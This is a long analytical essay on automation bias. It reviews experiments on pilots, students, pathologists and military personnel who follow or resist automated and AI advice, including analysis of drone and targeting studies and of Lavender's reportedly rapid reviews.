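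Both errors can happen in a command post. A soldier makes the first error by approving fire at a "hostile drone" that a camera shows to be a friendly aircraft, and the second by overlooking a real drone on the camera feed because the software has not raised an alarm.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, attribute such errors to people using the cue as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of looking for other information and thinking it through.

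Automation bias requires evidence that contradicts the automated cue. A pilot who follows a false warning that nothing contradicts has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that the evidence must be accessible in practice. They require that someone with the right training be able to recognise, with effort, that it contradicts the cue, and that the operator be able to reach it without an unreasonable burden.

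### The first experiments

Research on automation bias usually goes back to *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), a flight simulation study in which pilots had to decide whether to shut down an engine. Automated monitoring indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same error.

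Later accounts differ on what the percentages measure. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the lower figure for pilots and the higher one for crews. If crew members decided together, the study contained fewer separate decisions than pilots, and the percentages are less certain.

In another simulation, pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

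In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes measuring both kinds of error in 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right.

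The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

### Saving effort and trusting too much

One explanation of automation bias is that people rely on automated cues to save mental effort, since checking a cue takes work and the cue is usually right. On this account, people make errors mainly because they do not look at the other evidence, so showing them that evidence should largely eliminate the errors.

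The other explanation is that people trust the machine too much. They may believe it is more capable or objective than it is, because of its reputation or their own good experience with it. If so, we would expect some people to follow the machine even after seeing evidence against it, and we would expect advice to carry more weight simply because it comes from a computer.

Skitka tested the first prediction with written scenarios. In one, a computer reported a fire in a plane's first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. Students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Similar scenarios involved a car and a nuclear power plant, and a total of 200 students took part. On a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer, the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. When both sources were equally visible, the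 students as a group did not favour the computer, although some individuals consistently did.

This supports the effort explanation, but choosing on paper is easier than flying. The students also showed a separate bias toward action. When one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, they tended to prefer acting, especially if inaction was risky. A reviewer might therefore favor a wrong recommendation to attack both because it comes from software and because it calls for action.

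One piece of evidence for the trust explanation is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants judged from another player's record how likely that player was to cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

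People can trust a machine without thinking it highly accurate. Students in Skitka's joystick experiment thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still made errors by following it. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of commission. Skitka compares this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as when people clap less loudly together than alone.

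If responsibility is the problem, adding a second person may not help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made as many errors of omission and commission. Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a mammography study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow wrong AI advice, but also one in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

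### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people do not look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer shows weak bias by approving a house as a target without opening the latest photograph. The bias is strong if the reviewer opens the photograph, sees children's bicycles outside and concludes that a family lives there, but still approves the target because the software is usually right.

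What the reviewer did wrong depends on whether the bias was weak or strong. Weak bias is a form of negligence. Strong bias is what Jovchevski and colleagues call epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

Strong automation bias may be rare. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could open the system's readings to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis and 11 students followed it. The researchers then stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had seen.

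Six of the 11 students had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly. Three of these four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow on their screens was much lower. Only one knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

The four students who looked without taking in what they saw do not fit either type well. They tried to check, unlike people with plain weak bias, but they did not knowingly defer. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. An army therefore cannot use a log of opened files to prove that a reviewer considered the evidence.

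Jovchevski and colleagues also find strong bias in a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made 560 estimates with help from an AI. In 67 cases they gave up their earlier assessment for the AI's, which improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 worsened estimates, about 7% of the 560, as automation bias.

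That count relies on hindsight. The experts did the same thing in all 67 cases, and some may reasonably have doubted their first estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if the system's performance doesn't warrant it, however confident the person is in their own judgment. Their example of a loan officer is clearer. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, and knows that the AI's training data contained too few such applicants. The AI rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers because it is generally accurate. This is bias even if the officer feels unsure, because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

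### Complacency, overload, orders and aversion

Several other conditions can look like automation bias from outside. The table gives a change that could help an investigator tell them apart.

| Condition | What the person does | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the machine against accessible evidence | Errors continue even with enough time and freedom to refuse |
| Complacency | Stops monitoring a machine that has worked well | Errors fall after the person sees the machine fail |
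| Overload | Approves because there is no time to check | Errors fall when the person has more time |
| Obedience | Approves because refusal is forbidden or costly | Errors fall when the person may safely refuse |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejects advice that is better than their own judgment | Results improve when the person follows the advice |

Complacency overlaps with weak automation bias, since both involve a failure to check. Researchers usually use "complacency" for poor monitoring of an automated process and "automation bias" for following an aid's advice.

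A person can obey a machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending especially reliable. They still preferred to use them because this reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A reviewer who fears a reprimand for rejecting a target may behave the same way, and training them to be more sceptical would then change little.

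Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. People may avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms them. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, a single wrong diagnosis early on sharply reduced trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct ones to restore it. This drop in trust was not aversion, because the students could keep using the aid and check it more carefully instead of rejecting good diagnoses.

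Automation bias and algorithm aversion can exist in the same unit, and a remedy for one may worsen the other. A warning that makes reviewers reject more nominations will reduce wrong attacks, but reviewers will also follow sound advice less often. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people err. Organisations may then respond with training or new procedures that do not address the actual cause.

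### Approval within seconds

Jovchevski and colleagues apply their definition to Lavender, whose reviewers reportedly approved names within seconds. They argue that if the reviewers did not have enough time to check a name or act on what they found, the resulting deaths were examples of "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system and were not caused by automation bias.

If a commander imposes an impossible deadline, the commander is to blame for the rushed reviews, and calling the result a bias would make it sound like a weakness of the reviewers. But a quick approval doesn't prove that the deadline was short. A reviewer with ten minutes may use only 20 seconds because the list seems dependable. The public evidence on Lavender does not settle whether reviewers lacked time or trusted the list.

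An exercise could test whether a reviewer approves wrong target nominations because of automation bias or lack of time. Suppose a reviewer with 20 seconds per target rejects 8 of 40 wrong nominations, and each file contains clear evidence of the error. If the same reviewer rejects 32 with ten minutes per target, lack of time caused most of the failures. If the reviewer rejects only 10, automation bias becomes a more likely explanation, though the evaluators would also need to rule out poor skills and fear of punishment.

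Overload and bias can combine. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates much worse when they did. Automation bias among commanders may also cause the deadline. A commander who has read test results showing frequent errors, but still allows only 20 seconds because the software seems objective, is trusting a machine despite contrary evidence. The claim about misuse is therefore right for reviewers who had no time, but automation bias may still have contributed to the deaths.

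Applied consistently, the claim would also change how other cases are classified. Jovchevski and colleagues list the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 among the harms of automation bias. By their own standard, it is doubtful that the crew that fired on the Tornado showed automation bias, because they had almost no contrary evidence available.

### The operator's agency

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, strong bias is wrong partly because it interferes with the operator's autonomy, the ability to act on one's own beliefs and values. In their hypothetical example, a radiologist judges that a lump in a patient's lung is probably not benign, because it has irregular edges and the patient has smoked heavily. The software classifies the lump as benign, and the radiologist discharges the patient despite still believing that it probably is not.

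Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument does not cover people who are unsure. A radiologist who doubts their own reading and trusts the software more may act consistently by following it. The researchers look at such cases over time, because an autonomous person must be able to revise beliefs in response to evidence. One mistake by the software need not reduce anyone's trust in it, but a radiologist who repeatedly gives up correct judgments for wrong outputs, and never trusts the software less, may have stopped exercising that ability.

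Their third argument concerns institutions. If operators must write a long justification to disagree with software but none to agree, they may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. Computers' reputation for being objective and rational adds to this. In a study of 84 students, participants rated the same reasoning as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a human adviser.

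The arguments about autonomy explain why strong automation bias may be bad for the operator, but they carry limited weight in an armed force. Soldiers already act against their own judgment when they follow lawful orders, and most people accept this. The people whom a reviewer's decision may kill have a more serious complaint than the operator does.

### The duty to exercise judgment

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong bias breaches a duty to those people. In their view, respect for human dignity requires a person to make a moral judgment before an attack, because a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a life. Armed forces assign a supervisor to the machine to make that judgment, so the supervisor must be able to justify each attack with reasons specific to the case, such as who is in the building.

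A supervisor who defers to the system can only justify the decision by saying that there was contrary evidence but the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this insufficient when lives are at stake. The supervisor may still follow the recommendation, but only after reflecting on it and making the decision their own.

They also claim that a fatal error caused by such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system that people had openly authorised to decide. This is plausible as a complaint about honesty, because a force that promises human judgment and does not supply it misleads everyone who relied on the promise. It is less convincing as a claim about dignity, because it would mean that the force could improve its conduct by removing the supervisor, even though nobody would then consider the victim at all.

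### When deference saves lives

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot check in a reasonable time. A critic could go further and argue that deferring to the machine saves lives whenever it errs less often than the person, so a duty to exercise judgment would lead to more deaths.

A hypothetical example shows the force of this objection. A machine and an officer each label 1,000 radar tracks as hostile or friendly, and every wrong label leads to one death. The machine mislabels about 50 tracks and the officer, working alone, about 120. Always deferring to the machine therefore leads to about 50 deaths, compared with about 120 from always relying on the officer's judgment.

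The result does not change just because the officer sees evidence against the machine's label. If the officer's errors are independent of the machine's, both are wrong on 6 tracks. They disagree on 158 tracks, and the machine is right on 114 of these and the officer on 44. An officer who overruled the machine at every disagreement would prevent 44 deaths and cause 114. Following the machine against one's own assessment can therefore be the better policy, even though it can look like strong bias.

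But the officer and the machine may be good at different things. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tracks are in a corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to base. The machine labels all 100 hostile, although 40 are friendly. The officer has the flight schedule and vetoes the attack on 36 of the 40 friendly aircraft, but also on 6 of the 60 hostile ones. The officer therefore makes 10 errors in the corridor. Elsewhere the officer is much worse than the machine.

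| Policy | Errors in the corridor | Errors elsewhere | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the machine | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Always follow the officer | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Let the officer veto only in the corridor | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The machine and the officer have the same overall error rates as before, but only 20 people die under the selective veto. An officer who knew about the problem in the corridor and deferred there anyway, because the machine is right 95% of the time, would cause 30 more deaths than necessary. The loan officer makes the same mistake. A machine's good average is a reason to defer to it only when a person has no better information about the case at hand.

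The policy works only if tests have shown where the machine fails. It also requires the officer to leave the other 900 tracks alone, which may be hard for someone who thinks the machine is wrong about one of them.

Skitka's joystick experiment shows a similar pattern in real results. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it, even though they often erred when the aid did. A student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88. The aided group did better on the 88 events that the aid got right, with 83.03 correct responses against 71.85. The unaided group got almost all of the other 12 right. Adding the better result from each set gives about 95. That figure is probably too high, because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as a success. It still suggests that people and the aid could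 have done better together than either did alone.

Counting both kinds of error equally makes most sense in air defence, where a missed missile and a mistaken shot can both kill. With target lists, a wrong approval may kill a family, while a wrong rejection may only delay an attack. A machine that makes fewer errors overall could therefore cause more deaths than a cautious reviewer.

The objection changes the duty to exercise judgment but does not remove it. A duty that would lead to 70 more deaths in the first example is hard to defend, unless one believes that a human decision matters more than those lives. But someone still has to judge, on good evidence, when to defer to the machine, and answer for that choice. A commander can do this before an operation, and a supervisor must then stay alert for cases the commander did not foresee. A supervisor who defers under such a policy is following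 a considered decision rather than a habit.

### Questions and contrary evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two design remedies that make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. One is a reflection machine, which asks questions the user has to answer before deciding. It might ask a reviewer why the software nominated a house, what else could explain the phone signals from it and what information is missing. Haselager and colleagues developed the idea for doctors who use diagnostic software.

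A defeater shows the user a reason to doubt the recommendation. Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman distinguish an undercutting defeater, which challenges the data or method behind a recommendation, from a rebutting defeater, which supplies evidence for a different conclusion. For a suspected military building, an undercutting defeater might be a notice that the photographs are seven years old, while a rebutting defeater might be a recent photograph of a playground.

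Both tools take time, so they would not help the crew of a close-in gun. Reviewers could also start pasting the same answers into a reflection machine every day. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest using a language model to generate unpredictable follow-up questions, but they worry that the user and the model might adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging. A defeater can show only evidence that the system has, so it would not have helped at Minab if the software had only the old database entry.

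People can also start to ignore defeaters if they see too many. Suppose a system displays a defeater for 80% of wrong nominations and 10% of right ones. If 40 of 400 nominations a day are wrong, it displays 68 defeaters, and 32 of them (47%) concern real errors. If the software improves until only 4 nominations are wrong, it displays about 43 defeaters, and about 3 concern real errors. Reviewers would then have good reason to expect a false alarm, even though the remaining errors are the hardest to find.

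Jovchevski and colleagues test neither remedy. They cite research suggesting that reflection can strengthen users' critical abilities, and they leave the right number of defeaters for further study. Older experiments give some indirect evidence. Skitka's scenario studies support rebutting defeaters, because students showed no general preference for the computer when the contrary evidence was equally visible. However, some students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment looked at the readings without taking them in, which is a reason for caution.

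Simple reminders have done poorly. In the experiment with single students and pairs, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid for half of the participants, but this had no effect on errors. Telling people during training that they must verify instructions did not significantly help either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. A reflection machine requires more of the operator than a one-word reminder does, so it may work better, but its designers would have to show this. Explaining the software's reasoning is not a safe substitute, because some studies that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found that explanations made the bias worse.

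Experience of failure may be more effective. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once before. Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen it fail early kept checking almost everything even after their trust had largely recovered. The session lasted only about two hours, so the effect might fade over months of service. Still, if an army put known errors into its target lists to test its reviewers, the exercise might also train them.

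## Experiments on people who use military decision aids

Most of the experiments on automation bias described so far gave civilian tasks to pilots, doctors or students. Several newer ones used military decisions or military participants. In some, participants abandoned sound judgments to follow worthless advice, while in others soldiers ignored or resisted a machine. The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

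### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In one experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a robot in a laboratory, and in another, 423 American adults took part online.

Each participant visited twelve destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

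The robot told participants that it could process such images but might be wrong. In fact it disagreed with them at random, half the time. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. Both groups changed their decisions on whether to fire at similar rates.

In the half of the trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the online participants. People almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so over all twelve trials accuracy fell to about 63% among the students and about 53% among the online participants.

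These large losses are not clear evidence of automation bias, which requires accessible evidence against the machine. The participants had only their memory of a symbol seen for less than a second. On a scale of 0 to 100, the students rated their confidence in their first answers at 55 on average. Those who gave up an answer had been less confident in it (49) than those who kept theirs (66). They also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

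The experiments did not include a human adviser, so people might have followed a colleague who gave random advice just as readily. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Appearance also made little difference online, where participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text. The second figure is more relevant to targeting software, which has no face.

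### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied the adviser's description between rounds, so the same person might hear that it had been extensively tested and trained in one round and that it was still in training in another. The advice was right or wrong at random.

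The effect of AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20% of the time, and that this rate peaked at 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

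The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that well-informed people resist bad advice, or that they ignore good advice too. A further analysis somewhat supports the first reading. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, scoring nearly 70% compared with about 50%. But the top of the index represents few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

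Many participants could also hardly do the task. In the practice rounds, which had clear pictures and no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, when guessing would get 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right.

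In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested for automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer from the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

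### What the percentages count

Those two percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals also include trials in which the advice was right. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so the 702 civilians, with five easier rounds each, should have produced about 1,560 trials with AI advice, which is close to the researchers' total of 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is about 524 and the total is 516.

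About half of this advice was right, so the error rate on wrong advice alone should be about twice as high. A separate analysis of 870 trials with wrong advice confirms this. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and views on it, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is fairly certain.

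The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The civilian figure represents 718 of the 1,592 trials. If the advice was correct in half of the trials (796), civilians would have rejected correct advice 90% of the time. The count probably includes trials in which participants had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which is not a rejection of advice.

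The share of useful corrections that each group accepted can be roughly estimated. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 trials with correct advice and changed it in the other 29. If 77% of their first answers were right, as in practice, about 59 were wrong, so the cadets accepted about half of the corrections that could have helped them. The civilians changed their answers in about 78 of 796 trials. If between 52% and 65% of their first answers were right, they accepted roughly 20% to 30% of useful corrections.

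These estimates depend on how accurate the first answers were, and practice may be a poor guide to that. But they suggest that the cadets may have been both less averse to good advice and less prone to follow bad advice, whereas the published comparison shows no difference in aversion. The estimates also do not establish the cause. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, people may keep a wrong answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

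The cadets did pay attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it had supposedly gone through extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still in training. It hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The civilians of the same age barely reacted to either difference. (Another table in the paper gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison is safer than the exact levels.)

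Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' reaction as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. An army that called a poor system "extensively tested" might mislead careful soldiers more than careless ones.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Participants were less willing to approve strikes that an AI recommended than strikes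 that human analysts recommended, especially when many civilians might die. Showing them more of the information behind the AI's recommendation reduced this reluctance.

In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shereshevsky argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that repetition could turn this assumption into conventional wisdom. He is right that the experiments on pilots and students cannot establish how soldiers choose targets. His own experiments used a more realistic system and many more military participants than the others described here.

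But people who are more averse to an AI than to a human may still trust the AI too much. Suppose officers review 100 unsound strikes, and approve 70 when a human analyst recommends them but 60 when an AI does. The officers show aversion to the AI, yet they still approve most of its unsound recommendations. To measure automation bias, researchers would have to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the officers could have found out.

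The results also seem to conflict with reports that Israeli reviewers approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. One commenter on Schneier's page wondered whether participants acted differently because they were under scrutiny. The reviewers in Gaza may also have approved names quickly because of deadlines and orders, whereas an officer in an experiment has no commander demanding more targets. If Israeli personnel are wary of AI when they can decide freely, that suggests commanders caused the quick approvals more than the reviewers' own trust did. But the people in the experiments may have differed from those who reviewed Lavender's list.

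### Labels on a gun camera

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets from all three services controlled a simulated gun with a computer mouse. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, holding a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. The cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

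Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a program that recognises objects on video. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, but neither kind significantly changed how often the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

However, the cadets often misjudged what they saw. In one series of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they add up to the log-odds of a correct decision and can be converted into probabilities. For the clearer footage, the log-odds are 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 for a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88 for a camera, or about 93% and 29% correct decisions. On that assumption, the cadets shot the person with the camera about 70% of the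 time.

The cadets ignored the labels, even though a correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes. They resisted wrong advice only because they disregarded all advice, right or wrong. The experiment was also fairly small, and its estimates of the labels' effect were imprecise enough that it could have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

### Real and synthetic faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) worked with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory but tested civilians on a non-military task. In an online experiment, 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Every face came with guidance, which was wrong half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from an AI, and the others were told it came from humans.

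On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful, but their numbers do not really support this. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged such faces correctly 67% of the time. At that accuracy, people who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 26.8 of 40 faces when it was right and 13.2 when it was wrong.

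Compared with those figures, participants gave about 3.5 more correct answers when the guidance was right and about 4.1 fewer when it was wrong, so it influenced them by roughly the same amount in both cases. That also explains why their overall accuracy, 66%, was no better than without guidance. They could tell real faces from synthetic ones to some extent, but there is no sign that they had any other way to tell good guidance from bad.

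People agreed with the guidance on 48.4 of 80 faces when it supposedly came from an AI and on 46.9 when it supposedly came from humans, which was not a significant difference. As with the cadets at West Point, a person who follows a machine's wrong advice might have followed the same advice from a colleague. If so, replacing the machine with a human analyst would not remove the error.

### Why the results differ

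The experiments differ most obviously in how well participants could check the advice.

| Study | Participants | Evidence against wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online adults | Only a brief memory | Changed 58% and 67% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | A brief look, sometimes with a key feature hidden | Changed answers most often with some AI background |
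| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | A brief look with enough detail to decide | Followed 8.3% and 18.2% of wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | More information in some conditions | Approved fewer strikes on AI advice than on human advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Video on the screen | No detectable effect of labels |
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 online adults | A face on the screen | Right and wrong guidance had similar, small effects |

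People relied heavily on the machine when they had only a faint memory of the evidence, and much less when they could look at it. This fits Skitka's written scenarios, in which students did not favour the computer when the gauges were equally visible. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score is like the players of the drone game, while a gunner with a clear video feed is more like the Australian cadets. The same person could therefore defer to one military system and ignore another.

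Difficulty probably has a similar effect. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which had less time or more hidden features. The drone game set no time limit for answers, but extra time helps a reviewer only if there is something to check, and it could not bring back a symbol people had forgotten.

The stakes affect which advice people accept. In both of their experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found that people were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. The Israeli personnel were also most reluctant when the expected harm to civilians was high. This is the opposite of the bias towards action in Skitka's scenarios, where doing nothing could be dangerous. Reluctance to kill may protect people on a target list, where every nomination is a recommendation to attack,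 but it could be harmful when the software correctly warns a crew about an incoming missile.

The West Point cadets were also much better than the civilians at recognising the aircraft, and may have cared more about a task that resembled their future work. None of the three experiments with military participants found strong automation bias, which counts against assuming that soldiers simply follow software's recommendations. But all three gave participants either something to check or a reason for caution, so military experience may not explain the results.

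### Random and reliable advice

In the experiments that report an error rate, the advice was generally wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly buy a targeting system that inaccurate, and the same behaviour by its users can have very different results when the system is better.

When the robot disagreed with students in the drone game, they changed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate in those trials as overall. Because the robot's advice was random, their accuracy fell from 72% to 63%. If the robot had been right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, changing answers at the same rates would have raised their accuracy to about 89%.

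| Robot's accuracy | Students alone | Students with the robot | Always following the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 63% | 50% |
| 95% | 72% | 89% | 95% |

The students would have trusted the better robot too little, because always following it would have given 95%. Holbrook and colleagues call the students' trust excessive, and for a random robot it was, but the students had no way to learn which kind of robot they had. The experiment is better evidence that people cannot recognise worthless advice without feedback than that they trust every machine too much.

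People would probably also behave differently with a reliable machine. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that participants made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment with random advice might therefore underestimate how often people follow a reliable system's rare mistakes.

### A long shift under fire

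None of these experiments tested people who supervise a usually reliable system for weeks, in danger, with hundreds of cases a day. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the longest task involved 80 faces and four attention checks. The experiments therefore didn't test how people judge alarms when they are bored after several nights without an attack, or when rockets are landing nearby.

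One practical reason is that rare errors take a long time to collect. If a system makes one error in 100 nominations, researchers need 10,000 nominations to observe 100 errors, which would take a reviewer 25 days at 400 a day. Even then, the estimate of how many errors the reviewer catches could be off by about ten percentage points. If researchers make half of the advice wrong, they get enough errors in minutes, but they remove the long run of correct advice that might make a reviewer stop checking.

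The experiments also did not measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants could revise their answer only after receiving advice. The other experiments also asked participants to judge one prepared item after another, which is a different task from noticing an aircraft that the software has not flagged.

The experiments also leave out most of the pressure inside an armed force. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. A useful test would give every team the same software, but give some teams a commander who rewards speed and others a commander who rewards finding errors.

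To study longer periods, armed forces could insert known errors into the output that reviewers check throughout their ordinary service, and compare new reviewers with those who have worked with the system for months. These tests would include fatigue, routine and the presence of superiors, but not the fear of an attack.

### Training

The West Point experiment compared cadets, who had chosen a military academy and been admitted to it, with civilians, who had not. It did not test training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the results as evidence that training works. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey.

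West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and this may have helped. But once the researchers controlled for which group participants belonged to, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. One would expect some relationship if lessons about AI were the main reason for the cadets' success. However, the analysis tested only for a linear relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country experiment.

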